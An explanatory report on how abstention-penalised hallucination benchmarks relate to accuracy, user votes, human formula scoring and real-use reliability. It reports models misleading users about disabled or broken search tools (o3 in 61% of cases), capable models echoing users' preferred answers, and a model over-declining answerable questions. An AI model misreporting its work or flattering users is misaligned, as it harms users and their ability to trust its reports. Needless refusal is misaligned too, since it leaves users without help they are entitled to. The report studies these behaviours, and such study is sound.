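When AA-Omniscience launched, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combined ten other tests of subjects such as science, coding and mathematics, so the two could be compared without overlap. Jackson and colleagues found that models that ranked high on the index did not always have good net scores. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b, two open models, did well on the index but poorly on AA-Omniscience because they gave so many wrong answers. Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model that ranks below the leading models on most general tests, had a higher net score than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which are generally more capable.

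These examples show that the two rankings differ, but not by how much, because the comparison is a plot without a correlation coefficient. The rankings could still be strongly related overall, despite a few striking exceptions. Jackson and colleagues also found that models with higher net scores generally cost more to run, which suggests that the score rises with capability to some extent.

Open models with more parameters (the numbers set during training) generally answered more questions correctly. But larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, and size alone was a poor guide to the net score. Two Nvidia models, with 9 billion and 49 billion parameters, had higher net scores than other models of similar or larger size.

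Some of this irregularity follows from the formula. A small model with 10% accuracy can score anywhere from −80 to 10, depending on how often it guesses. The net score therefore mainly measures caution among models that know little, and knowledge among models that know a great deal.

The November 2026 results on version 1.1 have a similar split. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the three highest accuracy scores that Artificial Analysis lists. Two Gemini 4 models and Command A+ have the lowest hallucination rates, and on the older version the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest. So even a very small model can avoid inventing facts, although a model apparently needs to be large to know many of them.

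Comparing the net score with today's Intelligence Index is partly circular, because AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index. On the November figures, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 10.4 index points from the test and Fable 5.1 about 8.4. That two-point difference would contribute to any correlation between the index and the net score. Removing AA-Omniscience from the index before comparing them would avoid this, but Artificial Analysis plots the net score against the full index.

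Even a comparison without this overlap would probably find some relation, because models that do well on one capability test usually do well on most others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed Artificial Analysis data on 156 models and ten benchmarks. A single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores, and all ten benchmarks were strongly related to it. A new test that rewards right answers is likely to partly measure the same factor.

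### Which reliability measures track accuracy

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to check whether a safety benchmark measures anything besides capability. The title is their word for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They collected models' scores on 12 capability tests, such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They then found the weighted combination of these tests on which the models differed most, and used it as each model's capability score. For chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation across the tests. Finally, they calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability.

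They compared two calibration measures directly with accuracy. The table gives results for chat models, with every measure arranged so that a higher score is safer or better.

| Measure | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on MMLU | Accuracy | 0.955 |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Accuracy | 0.201 |
| TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | Capability score | 0.812 |
| Resisting the urge to agree with the user | Capability score | −0.668 |

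TruthfulQA and the Brier score correlated with capability or accuracy at least as strongly as capability tests correlated with one another, which was 0.675 on average. Calibration error was largely separate from capability. In the last row, more capable chat models were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred, which shows that a reliability problem can also get worse as models improve.

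The Brier score follows accuracy because it includes refinement as well as calibration error. Refinement depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right with probability *a* and states that same probability for every answer has a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. Lower is better, so the more accurate model scores much better, even though its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Ren and colleagues conclude that the Brier score can isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on one model, but is a misleading measure of calibration across different models.

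The same warning applies to abstention-aware scores. Averaged over all thresholds, the centred penalised score equals (accuracy − Brier score)/2, so accuracy affects it both directly and through the Brier score. No one seems to have applied the procedure from *Safetywashing* to net scores, but the formula suggests they would correlate with capability much more strongly than calibration error does.

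The models in *Safetywashing* ranged from one with half a billion parameters to the best open models of early 2024. Differences in accuracy may dominate the scores less when the models are closer in ability. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Each model gave an answer and a probability, from 0% to 100%, that the answer was right. A model that guessed at random among the four options and stated 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875.

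The questions came in four equal groups: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

| | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 |
| Random guessing at 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |

The main finding is that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model but Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated. Both had a Brier score of 0.103 to three decimal places, though, so the difference in calibration is very small. The human result is better evidence that higher accuracy doesn't always mean a better Brier score. The volunteer answered 70.5% of questions correctly and would have scored 0.208 by stating that confidence for every answer, but halved that score by assigning more confidence to right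 answers than to wrong ones. Gemini would have scored 0.143 by the same calculation, and varying its confidence lowered that by only about 28%. However, the human result comes from one person, who had internet access and one minute per question.

Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing at 25%, even though several had reasonable accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. Nearly all its stated probabilities were close to 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident about the puzzles and the words from books. Capability still mattered within each developer's range. The larger model of each generation had the better Brier score, and GPT-5 did better at its standard and high reasoning settings than at low.

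The kiosk question also shows a limitation of the test. A model can tell from the wording alone that it can't know the answer, which is easier than judging whether it remembers a fact. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, so the benchmark measures how well models state their uncertainty but doesn't separately reward abstaining.

If more capable models make fewer mistakes, a good reliability score should rise with capability, so a correlation between the two doesn't make the score useless. For someone choosing between models, the net score is most useful when the models have similar accuracy, because it can show a difference that accuracy doesn't, as it did for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. It adds little information when their accuracy is very different.

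### How votes relate to capability

Blind votes are the largest public measures of perceived capability, or how good people judge a model to be. In the *Safetywashing* data, rankings from Chatbot Arena, the best-known voting site, had a correlation of 0.621 with the capability score.

A newer French dataset gives a similar figure. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models in Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The vote ranking correlated at 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, across the 38 models found in both. Its correlation with GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the GPQA science questions, was 0.753. With LiveBench, a broad test for which only 17 models matched, the correlation was only 0.419.

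Presentation was also related to the votes. A typical difference in bold text between two replies (one standard deviation) went with 11% higher odds of winning for the reply with more of it, after accounting for the model, length and other features of style. For variety of vocabulary, the figure was 16.8%. Better answers may also be better organised, so this doesn't show that formatting misled voters. When Zilinskas and colleagues removed the estimated effect of formatting from the ranking, its correlation with the capabilities index fell slightly, from 0.717 to 0.703.

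There seems to be no published correlation between an abstention-aware score and preference votes. The fact that both are related to capability isn't enough to infer one, because two measures that each correlate with capability at 0.7 can have a correlation with each other anywhere from about −0.02 to 1. The closest available evidence comes from an audit of factual claims in real conversations.

### Arena's factuality audit

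In 2026, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) added a ranking that combines user votes with factual correctness. For a random sample of its "battles", in which a user compares two anonymous replies, a program splits each reply into claims and keeps those that can be checked on the web. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims with verified labels. The reply whose claims have the higher average probability wins the battle on factuality, and a larger margin counts as a stronger win.

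Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 battles in ordinary chat and 40,000 in which the models could search the web. Replies averaged five claims in ordinary chat and nearly ten with search. About 87% of the claims in ordinary chat were true, as were 89% of those with search.

Arena combines the two kinds of result with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. Normally, Arena chooses the ratings that best fit the votes. In the new ranking, it fits them to both the votes and the factuality results, with a weight of 75% on votes and 25% on factuality.

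Arena found a "weak positive correlation" between preference and factuality, without giving a coefficient, and called the two signals "largely orthogonal" (mostly unrelated). Claude models were generally better liked, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual. Two models from Meta and Baidu fell sharply when factuality counted for more. Preference scores rose over time for nearly every developer, but only OpenAI's models also improved steadily in factuality.

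Votes are evidently a poor substitute for checking facts. But Arena's factuality measure isn't a net score either, mainly because of how it treats a reply that makes no checkable claims:

| Which replies make checkable claims | Result on factuality |
|---|---|
| Both | The reply with the higher average wins |
| One, and its claims are true overall | Tie |
| One, and its claims are false overall | That reply loses |
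| Neither | The battle doesn't count |

On Arena, a true answer scores the same as an abstention, whereas on AA-Omniscience it scores one point more. Arena also averages the truth of a reply's claims instead of counting the true ones, so a reply with one true claim beats a reply with nine true claims and one false one. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) acknowledges that most people would prefer the fuller reply unless the stakes were extremely high, and that a model can be perfectly factual by claiming nothing. Arena includes the votes to stop such a model from reaching the top.

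AA-Omniscience and Arena's audit can give conflicting results for the same developer. No Gemini model scored above zero when AA-Omniscience launched, but five months later Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 33. Yet Arena found that the older Gemini 2.5 models were still Google's most factual and that Gemini seemed to be getting less factual. OpenAI did well in Arena's audit, although GPT-5.5 had guessed wrongly on most of the AA-Omniscience questions it could not answer.

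Differences in the questions probably explain part of this. On hard questions like those in AA-Omniscience, a model that is willing to guess makes many errors. Arena's users ask what they like, and if a model knows most of the answers, what it does when it doesn't know matters less. The newer Gemini models may also write longer replies, which leave more room for mistakes. Still, a rise of more than 30 points in net score did not come with more factual replies in ordinary chat, so it isn't safe to assume that one implies the other.

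### What users notice

Votes can reward factual accuracy only if people notice errors, and often they don't. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a fact-check of a small sample of conversations, which found at least one error in 9 of the 12 replies that made factual claims. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases, the user chose the reply with the most mistakes. Knowing the subject helped, though. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up.

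The sample is far too small to estimate an error rate, but it shows how users can misjudge what a model has learned. A fluent reply looks the same whether the model learned the fact or guessed it. An abstention could reduce this misjudgment because it removes a possible error, and because it could teach the user that the model answers only when it has good reason to.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether people draw that second conclusion. They showed each of 599 participants 18 exchanges with an AI system. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written true and false answers to the same everyday questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. One group saw only answers. The other groups also saw few or many abstentions, with or without a reason such as conflicting information. Nahar and colleagues call these abstentions "refusals", but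 the stated reasons were about missing knowledge, not harm.

Participants were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with abstentions. They preferred false answers to abstentions even though they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones. Giving a reason made abstentions more acceptable when they were rare, but not when they were frequent.

Participants also rated the answers of a system that sometimes abstained as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered. They had little reason to rate them higher, because the abstaining systems still gave false answers. A system whose abstentions removed most of its errors might earn more trust over weeks of use, but 18 exchanges is a short time to find that out.

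Participants with a strong need for definite answers, as measured by a psychological questionnaire, gave lower overall ratings to systems that abstained. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so they may be among the people abstention would protect most.

A model can also answer and add a warning. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which hedged wording made people less confident in the AI's answers and less likely to accept them, but did not make their own decisions more accurate. People trusted the AI less whether it was right or wrong. In another experiment, numerical confidence scores worked somewhat better, and people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions still did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A warning is most useful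 to someone who can check the answer or ask someone else.

These experiments suggest why preference and factuality are so weakly related. Replacing a plausible error with "I don't know" raises a model's net score by one point per question but probably loses it votes, while replacing the error with a right answer raises the score by two points and probably wins votes. Net scores should therefore agree with votes more closely when developers raise them by making models more knowledgeable rather than more cautious.

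### Would users abandon a cautious model?

The premise of Xing's commercial objection is that people dislike abstentions, and the experiment by Nahar and colleagues supports it. Explaining the abstentions did not help when they were frequent. Even when abstentions were rare and explained, average satisfaction was slightly lower than with a system that always answered.

Too much caution also makes a model less helpful, so users who complain about it may be right. Nahar and colleagues cite HalluLens, an earlier benchmark where Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted but declined 57% of the questions it should have answered. The same model's net score on AA-Omniscience was surprisingly good for its general ability.

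There are other reasons to doubt Xing's figure of 30% of queries. Many requests have no factual answer to withhold. In about a quarter of Arena's ordinary chat battles, neither reply made a checkable claim, and people who want a recipe or help with an email would rarely see an abstention. When users do want facts, how often they see an abstention depends on how much the model withholds. If a reply makes five claims, each with an independent 13% chance of being false, there is about a 50% chance that at least one is false. Users would not tolerate a model that withheld the whole reply whenever it doubted any part, but the model could leave out the doubtful claim and give the other four. Benchmarks with one fact per question therefore make abstention look more drastic than it would be in a longer reply.

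Satisfaction with a reply is also different from a decision to stop using a product. The participants had not chosen the questions and lost nothing if they believed a false answer. A lawyer who might file an invented citation, or a patient who might take a wrong dose, has a reason to prefer abstention, and the experiment could not reproduce that reason. On the other hand, real users can switch to a rival chatbot, which the participants could not do. If only one company made its model more cautious, it could lose users to a competitor whose model always answered, even if those users would be better served by staying. Settling this would require figures on how many people keep using more and less cautious versions of the same product, and no company appears to have published them.

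## Did penalising wrong answers make human exams better predictors?

The evidence from educational testing doesn't show that penalising wrong answers made exams better predictors of later results, such as college grades. Testers have argued about these penalties for about a century. Studies disagree about whether penalised scores are more consistent, and the scores also depend on how willing people are to take risks.

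### How formula scoring works

People can gain marks by luck on a multiple-choice test, so testers introduced formula scoring, also called the "correction for guessing". If each question has *k* options, the score is

*R* − *W*/(*k* − 1),

where *R* is the number of right answers and *W* the number of wrong ones. Blanks earn nothing. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, gives the example of someone who gets 25 right and 12 wrong on a test of 50 five-option questions and leaves 13 blank. The score is 25 − 12/4 = 22.

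A student who guesses blindly on 20 five-option questions gets 4 right and 16 wrong on average, and so gains 4 − 16/4 = 0 points, the same as for leaving them blank. Guessing raises the expected score if the student can rule out some wrong options. A student who eliminates two wrong options on each of 24 such questions and guesses among the other three gets 8 right and 16 wrong on average, and so gains 8 − 16/4 = 4 points.

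In the terms used for language models, the error penalty is 1/(*k* − 1) and the confidence threshold is 1/*k*. With five options, the threshold is 20% and the penalty is a quarter of a point, far milder than the one-point penalty in AA-Omniscience. The formula does give a one-point penalty for true–false questions, where a blind guess is right half the time. Blind guesses at open questions are almost never right, so a one-point penalty there does much more than offset lucky guesses.

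Because the threshold equals the success rate of a blind guess, answering never lowers a student's expected score. *To Guess or Not to Guess* (Budescu and Bar-Hillel, 1993) makes this point and recommends counting only right answers. Yet early instructions told students not to guess when unsure, which favoured those who guessed anyway. Later instructions usually advised students to guess if they could eliminate at least one option.

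The penalty can't change anyone's rank if everyone answers every question. It can improve prediction only if it changes which questions people answer. When someone answers all *N* questions, *W* is *N* − *R*, and the formula becomes (*kR* − *N*)/(*k* − 1), which depends only on the number of right answers. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, simulated exams with no penalty, a quarter-point penalty and a one-point penalty. When examinees answered every question and the pass marks matched the same level of knowledge, the same people passed under all three methods. Likewise, the net score of a model that never abstains is twice its accuracy minus 100.

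### The statistical case for a penalty

Blind guessing adds luck to a score. On 20 five-option questions, it earns 4 marks on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. Two students who know equally little can therefore easily score several marks apart, but they would score the same on those questions if both left them blank.

Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, found formula scoring, which penalises wrong answers, "clearly superior" under one assumption. As Frary summarises it, people leave blank only the questions they would otherwise answer at random. Even then, the gain may be modest. Lord had calculated in *Formula Scoring and Validity* (1962) that dropping the penalty usually lowers a test's correlation with an outcome only slightly, though the loss could still be as large as that from making the test much shorter.

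Lord called for experiments to test the assumption, and the results Frary summarises mostly count against it. In 1977, Cross and Frary found that students did better than chance when they answered questions they had first left blank, and that the marks they gained were related to personality. Rowley and Traub reported the same year that even students who believed they knew nothing about a question did better than chance. Angoff and Schrader found no such effect in large samples in 1984, but Albanese reanalysed their data in 1986 and found signs of it in one phase of the study.

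### Are penalised scores more consistent?

Reliability is how consistently a test distinguishes between people, on a scale where 1 means chance plays no part in the scores. Freeman (1952), in *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, could draw no broad conclusion from the experiments. Diamond and Evans reviewed the research in 1973 and found seemingly contradictory results. Frary judged the benefits and harms of penalising wrong answers to be generally minimal.

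Two more recent experiments also had conflicting results. *The don't know option in progress testing* (Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues, 2015) studied trainee radiologists, and *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* (Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues, 2017) studied medical students. In both, everyone took one test with a penalty for wrong answers and a "don't know" option, and another with neither.

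| Experiment | Participants | Reliability with penalty | Reliability without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravesloot and colleagues | 337 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues, test 1 | 298 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues, test 2 | the same 298 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

For the radiologists, the penalised test was more reliable in nine of ten comparisons. In those nine, the unpenalised test would have needed between 33 and 230 questions in addition to its original 100 to be as reliable. The radiologists answered true–false questions, where blind guessing adds the most random variation to scores, while most of the students' questions probably had more options. The statistical methods also differed. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues first removed questions with odd patterns of answers, such as those that stronger students tended to get wrong, and found more of these in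 the penalised tests.

Reducing guessing doesn't necessarily make a score more accurate, because a blank also hides partial knowledge. The Paris School of Economics describes a model in which the two scoring methods estimate ability with similar error, though rewarding blanks works better on short tests and encouraging everyone to answer works better on long ones.

### Cautious people lose marks

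The main objection to formula scoring is that people with the same knowledge can get different scores. Suppose two students take a test of 50 five-option questions. Each is sure of 30 answers and can rule out two options on each of the other 20. The bold student answers everything and the cautious student leaves those 20 blank.

| Scoring | Bold student | Cautious student |
|---|---|---|
| Formula scoring | 33.3 | 30 |
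| Right answers only, cautious student still leaves blanks | 36.7 | 30 |
| Right answers only, both answer everything | 36.7 | 36.7 |

Removing the penalty for wrong answers helps only because the best strategy becomes obvious and examiners can tell everyone to answer every question. Cautious students who still leave blanks don't benefit, and the gap between their scores and those of students who answer everything doubles.

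Ravesloot and colleagues found that, after accounting for training and background, radiologists' scores on the unpenalised test explained 27% of the variation in their penalised scores, and their use of "don't know" explained a further 8%. Radiologists who chose "don't know" more often had lower penalised scores than others with the same knowledge. The loss was greater for those who knew more, probably because they had more partial knowledge to use. The experiment didn't measure attitudes to risk directly, so something else could explain some of the 8%.

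Earlier research had found that men guess more than women, which raised the concern that penalties put women at a disadvantage. In this experiment, women chose "don't know" about 3 percentage points more often than men with similar knowledge and training. But women seemed better at choosing when to use it, and men's and women's penalised scores did not differ significantly overall. The participants were doctors taking a test they didn't have to pass, so the result may not apply to teenagers taking a competitive admissions exam.

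Caution can also help, since a student who is confidently wrong gains by leaving the question blank. Frary regards this advantage as no fairer than the usual disadvantage of caution. The way testers frame a rule may also affect how willing people are to guess. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* supports this idea with three experiments in which people said how sure they would need to be before answering.

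*The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. It used the results of 5,914 Dutch medical students whose schools had switched from a penalised test to one that has no penalty or "don't know" option and adapts its difficulty to each student. Penalised scores correlated at 0.74 with scores on the new test. But among students with the same penalised score, those who had left more questions blank did better on the new test. Each extra standard deviation of blanks went with a score 0.47 standard deviations higher in the first year and 0.22 higher in the fifth.

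There should be no such relation if students leave blank only the questions they would otherwise guess at random, because the penalised score then already reflects everything they know. The penalised tests therefore seem to have underestimated what cautious students knew, especially beginners. The pattern was not universal, though, and it mostly reversed within subgroups of fifth-year students. The later test measured only knowledge, so it can't show whether the students who left more blanks became safer doctors, which is the outcome a penalised score might be expected to predict.

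### Why the SAT dropped its penalty

The SAT, an American college admissions exam, used formula scoring until 2016. Each question had five options, so students lost a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. The College Board, which runs the exam, explained in *Test Specifications for the Redesigned SAT* (2015) that it was dropping the penalty to make the test simpler, help students use their time well and remove test-taking strategies unrelated to what the test was meant to measure.

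The redesign as a whole may also have had commercial reasons. *College Board Details New SAT Redesign With Release of Test Specs* (Adams, 2014) quotes Mark Schneider of the American Institutes for Research, who pointed out that the SAT was losing market share. The penalty wasn't discouraging many answers by then. The typical student answered 24 of every 25 questions, according to the teacher's blog Math with Bad Drawings (2014).

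The College Board then checked whether the new exam still predicted college grades. In *The Redesigned SAT Pilot Predictive Validity Study*, Shaw, Marini and colleagues (2016) gave a pilot version to 2,050 new students at 15 colleges and compared the results with those of 223,109 students who had taken the old exam.

| Correlation with first-year college grades | Old SAT, with penalty | New SAT, without penalty |
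|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Adjusted for colleges' selection of stronger applicants | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The SAT predicted almost as well after the redesign that removed the penalty, but this isn't a clean test of the penalty. The redesign also changed the content and cut the answer options from five to four, so better questions could have made up for any loss from the scoring. Students had also left very few questions blank under the old rules, so removing the penalty is unlikely to have changed their ranking much.

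### Confidence-based marking

The main alternative asks students how sure they are of each answer. In the version described by Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, students give a probability for every option, and a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy. A simpler scheme offers three levels of certainty:

| Stated certainty | Right answer | Wrong answer | Best choice if the chance of being right is |
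|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| Medium | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| High | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

The boundaries come from comparing expected scores. If *p* is the chance of being right, an answer given with low certainty earns *p* marks on average, medium earns 4*p* − 2 and high earns 9*p* − 6. Medium earns more than low when *p* is above 2/3, and high earns more than medium when *p* is above 0.8.

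Students have no reason to leave blanks under this scheme, because a low-certainty answer can't lose marks. The examiner therefore sees both what students know and how well they judge it, and can tell a lack of knowledge from overconfidence. van Wijk and colleagues cite studies in which this kind of marking improved reliability and students found it fair. But risk-averse students tend to understate their certainty when they are probably right, so attitudes to risk still affect the score. Early research looked mostly at reliability, and there is much less evidence on whether confidence-based scores predict later performance better.

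### What carries over to language models

Higher reliability is the best-supported benefit of penalties for people, but it matters much less for models because they can answer thousands of questions, while a radiologist can't easily answer another 230. Except in the true–false tests, the human studies also used much milder penalties than those proposed for models.

A language model's willingness to answer is separate from its knowledge, as it is for people. But models don't get nervous in exams, and an evaluator can state the scoring rule in every question. Developers can also retrain a model to suit the rule, whereas a person's attitude to risk is much harder to change.

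Differences in willingness to guess are a source of error in an exam meant to measure knowledge. With a deployed model, they are part of the outcome being predicted, because a user is better off with an abstention than with a false answer they believe. Ravesloot and colleagues make a similar point about doctors, who should know when they don't know enough to make an informed guess. The objection that penalties measure more than knowledge is therefore weaker for models than for students.

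However, willingness to answer, as measured in a test, helps predict behaviour in use only if it stays the same. A cautious student may well become a cautious doctor, but a company can make a cautious model answer more readily by changing its instructions. Evaluators could reduce this problem by having the model answer every question and state its confidence, as in confidence-based marking, then scoring it at the threshold the company plans to use.

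## Do the scores predict reliability in real use better than accuracy does?

No published study has scored a set of models both by accuracy and with a penalty for wrong answers, then checked which score better predicted the models' reliability in real use. Public figures allow comparisons of only three to five models, and the results conflict. In theory, the penalised score should predict reliability better than accuracy does, but only if the test resembles real use, and most tests differ from it in several ways.

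### When a penalised score must beat accuracy

Suppose a right answer is worth one point to a user, a wrong answer costs *L* points and an abstention is worth nothing. If a model answers a share *c* of the user's questions correctly and a share *w* wrongly, the user's average benefit per question is

*c* − *L* × *w*.

The penalised score uses the same formula, while accuracy measures only *c*. If the test questions, prompt and tools match those in real use, the test measures the same *c* and *w*, so the score equals the benefit apart from sampling error.

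The more accurate of two models can still be the better choice, but not when its extra errors do more harm than its extra right answers do good. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports SimpleQA results for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which it calls GPT-5-thinking-mini. Compared with GPT-5-mini, o4-mini answered 2 percentage points more of the questions correctly and 49 points more of them incorrectly. It is therefore the better choice only for a user to whom a wrong answer does less than 2/49 (about 0.04) as much harm as a right answer does good.

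An abstention may not be worth exactly zero, however. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point to the user, an error −1, and an abstention −0.2 because it wastes time. Rescaling these values so that an abstention scores 0 and a correct answer scores 1 (by adding 0.2, then dividing by 1.2) gives an error penalty of 0.67. If an abstention is instead worth 0.2 because the user then consults a good reference book, the penalty is 1.5. A test that deducts one point per error is therefore too harsh for the first user and too lenient for the second.

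### Questions that are harder than real ones

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience consist of questions that models find hard, and the questions most people ask are easier. This difference in difficulty can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, model X guesses freely, model Y often abstains, and a wrong answer loses one point.

| | X right | X wrong | X net score | Y right | Y wrong | Y net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
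| Hard questions | 55% | 40% | 15 | 45% | 10% | 35 |
| Easy questions | 97% | 3% | 94 | 92% | 2% | 90 |

Y leads by 20 points on a hard test, but X leads by 4 points on easy questions because Y also withholds a few answers that it would have got right. Y is better for the user only if more than one question in six is as hard as those in the test. Choosing by accuracy on the hard test would give someone who mostly asks easy questions the right model, but only by luck, since accuracy doesn't take errors into account.

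Hard tests also give a poor idea of how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. On SimpleQA without search, 42% of the answers GPT-5-thinking gave were wrong. The same model also wrote long answers without search to questions from LongFact, which covers objects and concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. According to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, between 1.1% and 3.7% of the claims in those answers were false. Counting claims instead of short answers can't explain most of a difference this large. The web has far more material on famous people and broad concepts than on the obscure facts in SimpleQA.

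### Search changes what caution is for

Search can remove most of the errors that a closed-book test measures. GPT-5-thinking got 55% of SimpleQA right without search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites 95.1% with search. That is close to the ceiling, since about 3% of the test's reference answers may be wrong. A model that gets 95% right has few errors left for abstention to prevent.

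Search also narrows the differences between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these accuracy figures from two parts of a Google benchmark:

| Model | Closed-book | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The gap between the first and last models fell from about 46 points closed-book to 11 with search. The two parts use different questions, so search may not account for the whole drop. The models stayed in the same order, but someone choosing by closed-book accuracy would greatly overestimate how far behind Claude would be with search.

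Caution still matters when search fails. In one test, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, and a grader checked whether the model misled the user about it. o3 did so in 61% of cases and GPT-5-thinking in 11%. The two models were one point apart on SimpleQA accuracy and seven points apart on net score, so neither score was much help in predicting this difference. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5-thinking on tasks with broken tools and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. This may have taught it to admit tool failures without making it more cautious about facts.

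### Long answers over several turns

HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, is closer to professional use than a set of short questions. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions after each opening question. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims.

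For the first three subjects, a program extracts claims from each reply, searches for the cited source and reads its full text. A claim fails if the source can't be found or doesn't support it. A true claim with the wrong citation therefore counts as a hallucination, so the failure rate isn't the share of claims that are false. For programming, the measure is the share of replies that contain an invented package, function or installation command. The table averages the four subjects.

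| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | not tested |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 64.8% | not tested |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 79.5% | not tested |

GPT-5.2 had a lower failure rate than Opus 4.5 without search but a higher one with it. A closed-book test that correctly ranked the two models without search would therefore rank them wrongly for users who have search. In some domains, failure rates were higher with search. GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6% on legal questions, and Opus 4.5's rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on programming.

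Search mostly stopped the models from inventing sources. On research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. But the cited source still failed to support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues suggest this is partly because the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. A model can retrieve the right paper and still make up what is in it, an error that has no equivalent in a closed-book test.

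In the subjects that required citations, models failed more often in later turns. Their input includes their own earlier replies, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn appeared again later. In programming, the failure rate fell over the conversation because the questions usually narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function. A test with one question per conversation can't detect either trend.

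Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and papers and others about invented ones. Models abstained much more often on these than in long answers, so short questions overstate how cautious models are in long replies, at least for the models tested. They abstained more on the invented items than on the obscure real ones, where they tended to guess. The choice of short questions therefore also matters, since a model that spots invented papers may still make up the contents of real ones.

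HalluHard is also an imperfect stand-in for real use, because the user is a language model and the questions are deliberately hard. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations per subject outside programming and checked up to five claims per reply. On a sample of about 120 claims, their program agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the reference supported the claim.

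### Error rates on ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI has published error rates on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with search on. In August 2025, it used a grading model with web access to find factual errors in replies from four models. Human checkers agreed with the grader on 75% of claims. When OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, it found that the grader had usually caught errors the checkers had missed.

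The production figures below come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The SimpleQA figures are for the same models without search, and the net scores are calculated from them.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA net score | False claims | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 15 | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
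| o3 | 54% | 8 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-main | 46% | −1 | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | −8 | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

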